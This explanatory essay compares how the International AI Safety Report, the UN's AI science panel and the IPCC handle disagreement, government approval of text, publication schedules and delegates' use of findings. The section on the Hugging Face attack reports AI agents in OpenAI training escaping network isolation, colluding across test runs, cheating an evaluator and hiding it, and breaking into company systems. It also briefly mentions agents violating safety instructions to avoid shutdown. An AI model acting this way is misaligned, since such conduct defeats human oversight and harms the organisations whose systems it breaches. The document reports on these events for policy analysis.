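In February, Bengio and colleagues set out several possible paths for AI progress, which the UN Panel did not do in July. The second edition of the Safety Report states that progress by 2030 could slow or stop, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically. It presents four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, and includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in collecting expert predictions.

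It is also more specific than the UN Panel about other disputes. On jobs, it reports that some economists expect new work to make up for what AI replaces, while others think widespread automation could considerably reduce employment and wages. On biological and chemical weapons, it says that it is hard to assess how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still hold people back. The UN Panel wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed for bioengineered agents and that the extent of the risk is "poorly understood", which gives a reader less idea of what to investigate.

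The Safety Report lists evidence gaps in each section, close to the claims they affect, rather than together at the end. It also distinguishes between risks with solid evidence from real cases, such as harm from AI-generated media, and risks that rest on laboratory studies, modelling or theory.

The way the report is run probably helps it report disagreement. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it as chair, but according to the disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor. Contributors don't have to endorse every sentence, so they have less reason to negotiate each one. But readers have to rely more on the chair and the writing team to fairly describe views they do not share.

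The Safety Report, like the UN Panel's report, is vague about scientific disagreement. It acknowledges that contributors "differ on some points" but does not list those points, and "some economists" could mean two people or half the profession. For its 2027 report, the UN Panel could choose five or six contested questions, ask each of its 40 members for a private estimate on each question before drafting starts, and print all the answers.

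## Giving governments a say over the text

After the experts agree on a draft, governments may want to change it. Scientists have their own habit of smoothing over disagreement, but a government may object to a sentence that every expert accepts, because it finds the sentence embarrassing or expects a rival to quote it in a negotiation. The assessment's designers have to decide in advance how much such an objection counts.

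### Five levels of control

The options below run from the least government control to the most.

| Procedure | Who decides the final wording | What protects the science |
|---|---|---|
| No review | The experts | Governments never edit the text |
| Comments the authors may reject | The authors or their chair | The authors can turn down any comment |
| Footnoted dissent | The authors, except that each government words its own footnote | The finding stays as written, beside the objection |
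| Amendment by qualified majority | The experts, unless a large majority of states outvotes them | The number of votes an amendment needs |
| Line-by-line approval | Delegates and authors together, by consensus | The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters |

For example, the experts might write that "once a developer lets people download a model, nobody can reliably recall it", and a government whose companies release such models might want to add "but the benefits outweigh the risks".

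With no government review, a government that wants words added to a sentence can complain only after publication. If it may comment on the draft, the authors can reply that the addition is a value judgement and leave it out. If the rules allow footnotes, it can state its view in one. A vote could add the words to the text if enough other states agreed. Under line-by-line approval, the government could not force the words in, because the authors would refuse them, but it could withhold its agreement to the original sentence until the other delegates gave up and deleted it.

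A government's footnote is not the same as a minority view among scientists. An older version of the IPCC's procedures, reprinted as *Appendix II* of an American book, required authors to identify differing views that had significant scientific or technical support, but a government can dissent without such support.

### Inside an IPCC approval session

At the IPCC, governments approve each line of the summary for policymakers, the part of each volume that most officials are likely to read. They accept the underlying chapters as a whole, without editing them. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, a review of environmental advisory bodies, describes the IPCC's process as scientifically independent except at the final stage of government approval.

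A session works roughly like this:

1. Governments receive the draft summary and send written comments. For the 2014 volume on the impacts of climate change they sent 2,600, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.
2. The authors answer the comments and revise the draft before anyone meets.
3. Delegates and authors gather for about a week. A co-chair of the working group, who is a scientist, takes them through the summary one sentence at a time on a big screen.
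4. Any delegation can ask for a change. The authors may accept it, offer a wording of their own, or refuse it because it contradicts the chapters.
5. If the delegates are stuck, those who care most about the sentence meet some of the authors in a smaller group and bring back a compromise.
6. The co-chair asks for approval. If nobody objects, the gavel comes down and the sentence is final.
7. If somebody still objects, the delegates return to the sentence later or drop it. A government can also ask the IPCC to record its differing view.

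The authors' right to refuse in step 4 is the main protection for the science. Space Daily's *IPCC must consider alternate policy views*, a copy of a Princeton University press release, says that governments may question the wording and the choice of findings but may not change scientific facts or add statements that contradict the science.

The strength of this right depends on the chapters. In September 2013, delegates discussed the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide people can emit before warming passes a given level. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. Critics also objected that a figure showing an almost straight-line relationship between carbon dioxide and temperature ignored other greenhouse gases.

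*Changing climate change* reports that review comments and rumours had warned the scientists who wrote the relevant chapter that some governments disliked the idea of a carbon budget. Expecting objections, they had taken care to support each sentence of the chapter. The carbon budget was reportedly the last part of the summary that governments approved.

The UN Panel's July report called a UN-based platform a promising place for dialogue but cited no research for this, so the claim would have been harder than some others to defend to a delegate who objected.

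### What delegates removed in 2014

Governments can sometimes get true statements removed from a summary, even though its authors can keep false ones out. In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's volume on mitigation, or ways to limit climate change. The scientists' draft included figures showing how emissions had changed in groups of countries sorted by income. By the end of the session, several important figures and paragraphs had been removed.

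The dispute was mainly about how countries were grouped, not the emissions data. The UN climate convention of 1992 divides countries into developed and developing, and gives the developed ones heavier duties. Grouping countries by income instead separated the richer developing countries, where emissions had risen fast, from the poorer ones. With governments about to negotiate a new climate agreement in Paris, a delegate from one of these richer developing countries could reasonably fear that others would use the figure to ask for more from her government.

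*The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on these sessions, argues that they make sense only in light of the IPCC's relationship with the UN climate talks. The Berlin session fits that view well. The same governments approve the evidence and then negotiate over what it implies, so a delegate who accepts a figure may later have it cited against them in the negotiations.

Three groups of authors who had worked on the volume discussed the episode in *Science* that July. They did not agree on what to do about it:

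- David Victor and colleagues rejected an obvious escape, which is to confine the IPCC to clear-cut scientific questions. Victor thought it impossible to disentangle its conclusions from policy, according to Carbon Brief.
- Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, called the complaint of government overreach "misleadingly simple". They wanted to keep approval, because governments come to own what they approve. National Geographic reported that they also wanted scientists and policymakers to talk more, and earlier.
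- Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx defended the result. They accepted that governments had changed the text but thought that the authors' involvement had kept it consistent with the chapters.

In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, Edenhofer also denied that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers, but he regretted the lack of wider consensus, particularly on how well past climate policies had worked. This matters because a government choosing a policy needs to know how earlier ones performed.

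Edenhofer and Minx are probably right that the summary was consistent with the chapters, but consistency is a low standard, because an accurate summary can still omit what a reader most needs. A specialist could still find the deleted figures in the full report, but a minister's adviser with an hour to spare would probably have read only the summary.

AI assessments would face similar fights. A chart of computing power by country would show the shares held in the United States and China, and either government might object to the grouping without disputing the numbers. Authors could reduce the risk by grouping the data in more than one way, for example by income and by region. They could also publish a list of everything delegates deleted, with the page of the full report where each item remains.

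### How much do summaries change?

The Berlin session is famous because it went badly. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with final texts to look for a more general pattern. Government review and approval usually made the summaries longer, by 17% to 53% across recent assessments. Summaries shrank when a subject was politically sensitive and delegates failed to agree, as happened in Berlin.

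In *How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries* (2016), the researchers also examined every revision to one summary they knew well. Most changes came before the session, when the summary's authors were answering written comments. Those changes largely made the text clearer and more rigorous or added explanation. Changes during the session had more to do with policy relevance, fuller sets of examples and finer points of expert judgement.

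This timing suggests that an assessment could get much of the benefit of government review from written comments alone. It would lose some of what delegates add in person, but the authors would keep control of the text.

The study has two weaknesses as a defence of approval. Word counts are a poor measure of what a summary lost, since a text can grow by a third and still lose its most useful figure. The researchers were also close to the process. Christopher Field, one of the four, had co-chaired the working group on impacts. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, he called approval "a little jewel" because he saw it as the only place where scientists can test their explanations on governments.

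### Does approval make findings harder to disown?

The best reason to put up with government approval is that ministers will find it awkward to call a sentence biased or foreign if their own delegate agreed to it. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes approval as making member states active participants who come to own the content. Mach, speaking in *Climate summaries 'for grownups,' but not too difficult for policymakers* (2016), thought agreeing on every sentence had this effect on the scientists too.

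But a government can approve a report and later decline to endorse it. In October 2018, governments approved the IPCC's summary on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. Their earlier approval may help explain why they objected to the word "welcome" rather than to the science.

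The sense of ownership may also be limited to the officials who attended. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* found that British members of parliament underestimated how soon global emissions have to peak, although this is one of the IPCC's main messages and a British delegation had approved it line by line. Approval can stop a foreign ministry from rejecting a finding, but someone still has to tell legislators about it.

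### The Safety Report: governments advise and the chair decides

When the UK government published the principles for the Safety Report in February 2024, it described them as inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, but it did not copy the IPCC's approval procedure. The governments' nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel comment on drafts without voting on them.

Under the UK government's procedures, the advisory panel should meet at least twice while the authors are preparing a report. Yoshua Bengio chairs these meetings, and the secretariat collects the comments. He and the secretariat try to find a consensus, but if they fail, he decides. The advisory panel then sees a near-final version. Members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

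The Safety Report therefore lets its authors reject comments and lets advisers record their dissent in footnotes. This protects the authors well, as long as the chair is fair. An adviser who thinks the chair is unfair can add a footnote but cannot appeal to anyone above the chair.

For the second edition, outside specialists reviewed early drafts before the advisory panel saw a combined draft. Senior researchers, companies and civil society groups also reviewed the combined draft, so a government's nominee was one of many reviewers. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only".

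The UK government's July 2025 list of the advisory panel's members includes professors, civil servants and Sony's chief technology officer, whom Japan nominated. The UN nominated Amandeep Gill, who now coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. Some members can probably speak for a government and others only for themselves, so a comment from the advisory panel may not reflect a state's position.

#### The American refusal

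The July 2025 list had 30 countries, including the United States, whose nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The United States dropped out, and the report published in February 2026 lists the other 29.

Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the second edition. It had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. Its reasons are unclear. It may have disliked the content, but it was also leaving other international arrangements at the time, including the Paris climate agreement.

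There is no public sign that Bengio's team changed the text to win American support. The American comments and the earlier drafts do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the team adopted any of the suggestions. The report came out before the summit in New Delhi as planned.

The report lost less than it may seem, because its backing was never very strong. Bommasani described the first edition as having the endorsement of 30 nations, but the second edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A listed country has helped with the report without promising to agree with it.

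The UK government expects members of the advisory panel to share and promote the findings in their own countries. Without a US nominee, nobody has that job in Washington, and most of the companies the report discusses are American.

The Safety Report lost the support of the United States, and its text stayed the same. Under IPCC-style line-by-line approval, the United States would have had more reason to stay, because it could have held out for softer wording. Such a process might have kept US support, but with changes to the text.

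### A council of 40 states

During the negotiations over the UN Panel, Morse, Trager and Lall's *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) suggested a middle course between advice and consensus. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to a council for three-year terms. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to governments or companies would write the annual report, and the council would have to approve it.

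Any state on the council could add a footnote saying that it disagreed. Changing the experts' words would require a two-thirds vote of the council, or at least 27 of its 40 members. The council would try to approve the whole report by consensus, but could also approve it by a two-thirds vote.

Morse and colleagues borrowed from bodies that deal with other technical subjects, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a board of 35 states, and the UN's civil aviation agency, which has a council of 36. The researchers compared the footnotes to treaty reservations, which let a state join a treaty but exempt itself from one of its paragraphs.

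#### One sentence, several votes

As an example of how the rules would work, one state might propose adding "but the benefits outweigh the risks" to the invented sentence about downloadable models, and the experts might object that they have no evidence for that comparison.

| For the amendment | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 18 | 0 | It fails, five votes short. The experts' sentence stays, and the 22 can add footnotes |
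| 27 | 13 | 0 | It passes over the experts' objection, and the 13 can add footnotes |
| 19 | 9 | 12 | It fails if the rule counts all 40 members, but passes if it counts only votes cast |

In the 22–18 case, the proposal works better than consensus. Readers still see the sentence, even though a majority of states dislikes it, and they also see the names of the objectors. Under the IPCC's procedure, a single determined delegation might have gotten the sentence deleted.

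It works worse in the 27–13 case. IPCC delegates cannot insert a claim that contradicts the chapters, however many of them agree, because the chapter authors can refuse it. Morse and colleagues would let 27 states overrule the experts without requiring the amendment to match the evidence. Readers could still compare the text with the separate reports from the experts' working groups, which the council could not amend, but few would.

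The last case depends on how the voting rule is worded. Morse and colleagues wrote of approval by two-thirds of the members, but they also cited the General Assembly as a model, and the Assembly counts only members who are present and vote. If the council did the same, 19 states could rewrite a sentence while 12 abstained.

If approving the whole report takes 27 votes, 14 states can block it even though they could not amend any of its text. They could privately offer the experts their votes in return for softening the sentence about downloadable models. Morse and colleagues do not explain what would happen to a report that did not get enough votes.

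The council's make-up also matters. The G77 has 134 members, so it would hold about 28 of the 40 seats on a council that mirrored the UN's membership. If its members voted together, they could amend any sentence on their own. They disagree about AI too often to do this regularly, and Morse and colleagues wanted leading AI countries to have seats by custom. Governments in Europe and North America would probably still have seen this arrangement as the political control they were trying to avoid.

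The proposal would be safer if the experts could reject any amendment that contradicts the working groups' reports, as IPCC authors can. If the council refused to approve a report, the experts should also be able to publish it marked as unapproved, which would leave a blocking minority with much less bargaining power.

### What the UN Panel gives up

Governments did not give themselves any of these powers over the UN Panel's text, and the United Nations does not approve it either. The experts alone decide its content, so neither governments nor the UN could remove a chart in July because of how it grouped countries.

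This weakens the Panel's claim on governments, because a delegate at the Global Dialogue can truthfully say that her government had no part in the report. Developing countries that asked for a larger role in the Panel have less reason to treat the findings as theirs, and a government that voted against the Panel's membership, as the United States did, has even less.

Without a line-by-line session, the Panel also loses delegates' questions about what a sentence means and which countries an example leaves out. A finance ministry official might have questioned the July report's mismatched productivity forecasts, and a delegate from a country with few AI specialists might have asked what "can accomplish" meant in the sentence about software tasks.

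Line-by-line approval would still be a poor choice for the Panel. It requires delegates who want a text badly enough to compromise, and the United States objects to the UN dealing with AI at all. It would also favour large delegations, since a lone diplomat cannot attend two small-group meetings at once. And the experts would be defending claims about a young field, where the chapters supporting a sentence may rely on a few preprints.

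Written comments from governments would recover much of what the Panel gives up. The Panel could send a draft to all 193 member states, let its experts reject any comment, and publish each comment with a short reply. A government that had received a reasoned answer to its request could no longer say it had not been consulted. Publishing the comments would also discourage governments from asking for changes they would not want to defend in public.

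Footnotes are riskier when 193 states could dissent. The Panel could limit each state to one footnote per finding and require each footnote to cite published evidence, which would exclude objections based only on embarrassment. It could try both ideas on a thematic brief, which has only a few pages to argue about, before using them on an annual report.

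## Setting the publication schedule

If a panel spends six months collecting and answering comments from 193 governments, more people will have checked the text, but its evidence will be six months older when delegates read it.

### Late reports and postponed decisions

A report can come out too late for the meeting or vote it was meant to inform, or a government waiting for a report can put off a decision it could already make.

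Publishing faster only solves the problem of late reports. It could also encourage governments to postpone decisions, because with annual reports and briefs in between, another publication is always coming. A minister who doesn't want to regulate AI can sound responsible by asking to wait for the next one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gave such a minister an argument when its July press release described the new report as a foundation for its "first comprehensive report in 2027". In the same release, António Guterres warned that "the cost of waiting is rising", and UN News (2026) quotes him as telling governments "do not wait".

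The experts call the underlying problem the evidence dilemma. Citing the Safety Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in the July report that policymakers need evidence to make major decisions about AI, but research lags behind the technology, so the evidence may come too late. Policymakers may regulate the wrong thing if they act early, but by the time they have waited for evidence, the harm may be widespread or a developer may have released a model that nobody can recall.

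The dilemma is serious when a decision is hard to reverse and better evidence might change it. Many decisions are easier. For example, a government could require hospitals to record errors made by AI tools. The rule would be cheap and easy to repeal, and it would produce some of the missing evidence. The UN Panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and wrote that most of the instruments governments need already exist.

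### How often assessments appear

Oweke notes that the six- to seven-year cycles of the IPCC and the three-year cycles of IPBES leave time for extensive review, so the final reports can withstand scientific scrutiny. The IPCC was once a little faster, publishing its second assessment five years after its first.

The Safety Report comes out about once a year. The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. A shorter "Key Update" on advances in AI capabilities came out between them, in October 2025, so governments never waited more than about nine months for a new publication.

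The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also has to report once a year, but its deadline depends on the diplomatic calendar. It plans its next report for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, only ten months after the first Dialogue.

### How the experts made the July report

At the members' first meeting, held online on 3 March 2026, Guterres told them they were in "a race against time" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). They had a few months to agree on working methods, choose priorities, form working groups and write an assessment.

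Volunteers from all five UN regions produced the report in three months. They held one three-day plenary in person and more than 60 virtual meetings, almost five a week. The report had 386 references, while the 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues had 1,451 references and 220 pages.

Outside review seems to be the main step that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI left out. The Panel mentions no external reviewers in its account of the process, and describes the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts". By contrast, outsiders reviewed the 2026 Safety Report before publication.

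The July report contains several errors that a fresh reader would probably have caught:

- In the summary, the experts write that automated chemistry laboratories increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold. In a later chapter, the tenfold increase is in the amount of data the laboratories produce, which doesn't necessarily lead to ten times as many discoveries.
- According to the summary, more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, compared with 1940.
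- The box on cyberattacks describes a "1,000% surge" in Firefox security fixes. A rise from between 20 and 30 a month to 423 is an increase of about 1,300% to 2,000%.

None of these errors affects a main conclusion, but two are in the summary, the part busy delegates are most likely to read. The experts could reasonably reply that the first Global Dialogue would otherwise have had no report, and that they had called theirs preliminary. For the 2027 report, they could at least give a few outside specialists two weeks to review the summary.

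### How quickly a finding ages

The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months, according to the July report, which relies on METR's measurements. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

Suppose a panel stops accepting new evidence three months before publication and replaces its report a year later. The evidence is three months old when the report comes out and 15 months old just before the next one. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(15/4), or about 13, over those 15 months. Agents that could complete two-hour tasks according to the report would by then be completing tasks of almost 27 hours. With a seven-month doubling time, the figure would be just under nine hours.

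| Schedule | Age of evidence in use | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | 3 to 15 months | 1.7 to 13 times | 1.3 to 4.4 times |
| Annual report with six months for approval | 9 to 21 months | 4.8 to 38 times | 2.4 to 8 times |
| Annual report with an update after six months | 3 to 9 months | 1.7 to 4.8 times | 1.3 to 2.4 times |

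If approval took six months, the figures delegates received would therefore be out of date by a factor of at least 2.4 on the day of publication. The update would have the same three-month cut-off as the annual report and would be most useful late in the year, when the annual figures are oldest.

When it was published, the July report was more current than this, because its newest source was from 1 June, a month earlier. By May 2027 that source will be 11 months old. In that time, task lengths would grow about threefold if they doubled every seven months, and almost sevenfold if they doubled every four. Much of the other evidence was already older at publication. The experts acknowledged this for one set of tests on AI research tasks, calling the published results "a floor, not a ceiling".

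These calculations assume that the trend continues, and they apply only to the length of certain software tasks that agents complete about half the time. The trend does not measure reliability, skill at other kinds of work, how many people use AI, or how much harm it does or could do.

Many test scores can't keep doubling because they are capped at 100%. On CyberGym, a test in which agents reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year, nearly a fourfold increase. It can now rise by only about another fifth, so a flat score next year might only mean that the test had become too easy.

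Other findings in the July report will probably change little by 2027. A quarter of the world's population is offline, and AI developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. A panel could update its figures on AI capabilities every few months and leave subjects that change more slowly for the annual report.

### Testing the July report against the Hugging Face attack

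The first major test of the July report was a cyberattack by AI agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes how, between May and July 2026, agents in cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI got around network restrictions and communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up*.

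The activity began before the report came out, but OpenAI only disclosed it in July. A later evidence cut-off would not have helped, because the evidence was still inside the company. The ageing calculation leaves out the delay between an event and its disclosure.

Three of the report's findings held up well:

- The experts had warned that groups of agents create new risks, including collusion, which tests of a single agent cannot detect.
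- They had written that evaluators should test the whole system, including its tools and surroundings, and not only the model. The attack exposed weaknesses in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response.
- They had said there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions.

Two other parts of the report soon became outdated. In the summary, the experts illustrated disobedience with laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The attack on Hugging Face later provided an example that affected another company's real systems. The experts' advice on continuous measurement also looks incomplete, because it concerned how systems behave after release, and the EU reporting duty they mentioned covers products already on the market. Neither measure would have covered the attack, which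 the agents carried out during internal training and testing.

The report deserves only some credit for the findings that held up. A statement that agents "may" create new risks together would fit many possible events, and the experts gave no probability or date that the attack could have proved wrong.

### The IPCC's argument over dates

Governments can also use a schedule to influence a negotiation. The IPCC's member governments have to agree on when its reports will appear, and they argued for years about the schedule for the seventh assessment. They mainly disagreed over whether the three main volumes should be ready for the 2028 global stocktake, which reviews countries' progress under the Paris climate agreement every five years.

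The European Union and small island states were among those who wanted the volumes in time. Others, including India, Saudi Arabia and China, objected that a tight schedule would leave too little time for research from developing countries, and for those countries' experts to take part and review drafts.

IPCC delegates met in Istanbul in January 2024, Sofia that summer, Hangzhou in early 2025 and Lima in October 2025, and each time left without agreeing on dates for the three volumes. In Hangzhou they agreed on the outlines, which let the IPCC recruit authors. The authors first met in December 2025, before governments had agreed on when the volumes should be finished.

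The objection may well be sincere, since research on poorer countries is scarcer. But because the IPCC decides by consensus, a government that wants to keep a finding out of the stocktake can refuse to agree on a date, without disputing the finding itself. Outsiders can't check the motive for a delay the way they can check a weakened sentence against the chapter behind it. A default date that applied unless governments agreed on another would make it harder to gain from a deadlock.

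The UN Panel is better protected from delay because the General Assembly tied its report to the yearly Global Dialogue. A government that dislikes a finding can't hold up publication by withholding its agreement. But the experts must publish on time even if an important study is due a month later.

### Thematic briefs and their price

The UN Panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face attack, on 21 September 2026. In July the experts had named the environment, child safety and governance instruments among the likely subjects for briefs, but not AI agents. They were therefore responding to the attack rather than following their plan.

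The brief came out about two months after OpenAI's disclosure and almost eight months before the next annual report is due, as world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. The experts used disclosures from both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. They did not estimate the likelihood or timing of a severe loss of control, and they described safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any.

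Publishing this quickly allows less scientific scrutiny, as Oweke points out. The experts published the brief as an "advance unedited version", with updated versions to follow and earlier ones still listed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, also shows signs of haste, as it quotes a Panel member saying the same sentence twice in a row.

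Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a more serious criticism in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because the company gave them a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate routes to it and enforced few rules. They see this as a failure of corporate oversight, and say the experts drew attention away from liability by treating the attack mainly as a problem with the model.

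Tucker and colleagues also object to language that attributes human motives to agents, such as the statement that they "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all". The experts had explained that words like "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand and did not imply humanlike minds. But "willingly" goes beyond that shorthand, and an outside reviewer would probably have asked for a plainer word.

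The charge that the experts ignored the company's part is less convincing. They wrote that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices", and they discussed civil liability and the difficulty of proving who caused a loss. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* also quotes a passage from the brief on the security failures. The disagreement is about emphasis, and it depends on whether ordinary security would have contained the agents. If it would have, Tucker and colleagues are right that a familiar failure has been made to look new. But the experts are right to worry about how companies train agents if more capable ones would have found another way out. One attack isn't enough evidence to settle this, but outside security engineers could have argued the point in the brief.

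The Panel could add review without delaying publication. It could send each brief to outside specialists on the day it is published, give them six weeks to comment, and then post a revised version with their comments. Delegates would need to be able to tell which version they were reading.

Briefs that respond to events also tend to follow the news, so they are more likely to cover a cyberattack, which has a date and a victim, than a gradual problem such as children's growing dependence on chatbots. The Panel could reserve some briefs for slow problems and publish in advance what would trigger the others. Possible triggers include an incident that spreads from one company to another and new evidence that contradicts a sentence in the summary.

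### Putting dates on claims

An easier remedy is to give the date of the evidence next to each finding. In July, the experts wrote that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models, had risen from 8% to 45% "in 16 months", without specifying which 16. The chart beside it has two titles, one ending in April 2026 and the other in May. If they had written "The best published score was 45% in April 2026", a delegate in December would have known how old the figure was.

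Authors can also estimate how long a claim will remain useful. If readers can tolerate a figure that is wrong by a factor of *k*, the figure remains useful for *d* × log₂(*k*) months from the date of the evidence, which for a factor of two is the doubling time. With a three-month cut-off, a claim about task length would therefore expire between one and four months after publication. The authors could print a "check again after" date beside the claim and update only that figure online.

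### Decisions that do not wait

Whether a government should wait for a report depends on the cost of the delay. In the earlier example of an imaginary panel of 40, 12 members put the chance of an accident by 2030 at 60% and the rest put it at 5%. Protection would prevent a loss of $100 million, and finding out which group is right would be worth $3.5 million to the minister.

If the minority is right and the risk is spread evenly over the 42 months from July 2026 to the end of 2029, going without protection costs an average of about $1.4 million a month. There is a 30% chance that they are right, so the expected cost of waiting is about $430,000 a month. After a little over eight months, that adds up to more than the answer is worth.

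The minister should therefore wait for a brief due in three months if it will settle the question, but not for an annual report due in ten months. In practice, few reports settle a question completely, so she should be less willing to wait.

Governments can also decide in advance what they will do when new evidence arrives. A law might require outside testing now and stricter controls on access once testers find that a model can carry out a specified kind of attack without help. The next report would then lead to action instead of another debate. Such a law needs a backup test because the first may stop working, as METR's current measurements do above 16 hours.

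## Handing the findings to negotiators

Governments can receive a report on time and still do nothing with it. Much depends on how the assessment is connected to the meeting where delegates talk. A formal link can have up to five parts:

- an agenda item, so that delegates reach the report during the meeting
- a presentation by the experts who wrote it
- time for questions, with answers in the room or in writing
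- a duty to respond, under which governments say what they will do about a finding or why they will do nothing
- a route for new requests, so that delegates can ask for what is missing

The first two take governments about an hour. A duty to respond is much rarer between states, though some countries have one in domestic law. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, ministers must respond to their climate advisers' yearly progress report by a fixed date.

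Without that duty, a government can welcome a report and ignore it. Diplomats who "welcome" a report praise the work without accepting any of its findings, so nobody can later ask what their governments did about a particular one.

### The presentation in Geneva

The UN Panel published its report on Wednesday 1 July 2026, late in the afternoon Geneva time, and the Global Dialogue opened the following Monday. Delegates therefore had two full working days to read it.

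In a draft programme posted by UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, the co-chairs were to present the report, followed by "brief reflections" from other Panel members, member states and stakeholders. The final timetable, reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gave the session one hour. *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the plenary, shows that Panel members used the full hour. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa spoke first, then one member from each of the seven working groups. Ressa handed over the report with the words "Please act", and the meeting moved on without a question from the floor.

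The speakers did make the findings vivid. Ressa told delegates that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health minister is more likely to remember that error than a statistic about under-represented languages.

But delegates had good reasons to ask questions. Joëlle Barral, who presented the findings on science and health, praised AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind made AlphaFold and employs Barral, but she introduced herself only by name. She also said that automated laboratories had brought a tenfold rise in data, while the report's summary described a tenfold rise in the speed of discovery, and nobody asked about the difference. Song Haitao, who presented the findings on governance, said that China had empowered developing countries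 by working with the UN. He was speaking through an interpreter, so the wording may be inexact, but a delegate could have asked whether all 40 experts had agreed to that statement.

### What governments did with the report

Ministers and heads of government spoke next. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against letting the meeting become "two days of scripted national statements". Much of the first morning consisted of such statements. Most speakers had three minutes, leaders and groups of countries had five, and the organisers cut the microphone when time ran out.

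Five of the first 20 speakers in the United Nations transcript mentioned the Panel's work:

| Speaker | What they said about it |
|---|---|
| Luxembourg | It would help political leaders make the right choices |
| Lesotho | It rightly stressed that AI's impact depends on policy choices |
| G77 and China | It confirmed concerns that developing countries had raised throughout |
| Algeria | It took note "with appreciation" |
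| Spain | Science was reminding governments that the window of opportunity was narrow |

None of the five disputed a finding or said their government would do anything differently because of one. Most of the 20 had probably written their speeches before the report came out, which would explain some of the silence.

The G77's statement was the most specific. Its speaker listed the concentration of computing power, data and expertise, and the unequal capacity to govern AI. But when a government quotes a finding that confirms what it has argued for years, this doesn't show that the finding influenced it, and citing a finding it disliked would be better evidence.

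Findings also change as people repeat them. Saudi Arabia's communications minister said, without naming a source, that two countries held 90% of the world's computing power and AI patents. The figure matches a combined share in the Panel's report, where the United States has about 75% and China 15% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. If he took it from there, he left out that it covers only those 500 machines, and he added the patents.

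#### The large powers

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States sent a working-level official. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. The response was not quite a welcome, but it was warmer than the American vote against the Panel's members in February.

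China's industry minister did not mention the report. He made three proposals, on equal rights to develop AI, open-source cooperation and global governance, and invited delegates to a conference in Shanghai later that month. According to the UN transcript, China had welcomed the Panel at the General Assembly's June hearing and asked it for "practical, effective, and actionable" recommendations. The Panel does not make recommendations, so China did not receive any.

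The European Union was the most supportive. It wanted discussions based on "a credible, independent scientific baseline", according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, an article by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Here the EU was supporting the idea of having a panel, which is easier than agreeing with the panel's findings.

### The thematic discussions and the Summary

After the speeches, the Dialogue split into four thematic discussions on AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. eTrade for all describes these discussions as where the Dialogue addressed the Panel's findings. The organisers ran them two at a time, with safety opposite human rights on the second morning, so a country that had sent one diplomat had to miss half of them.

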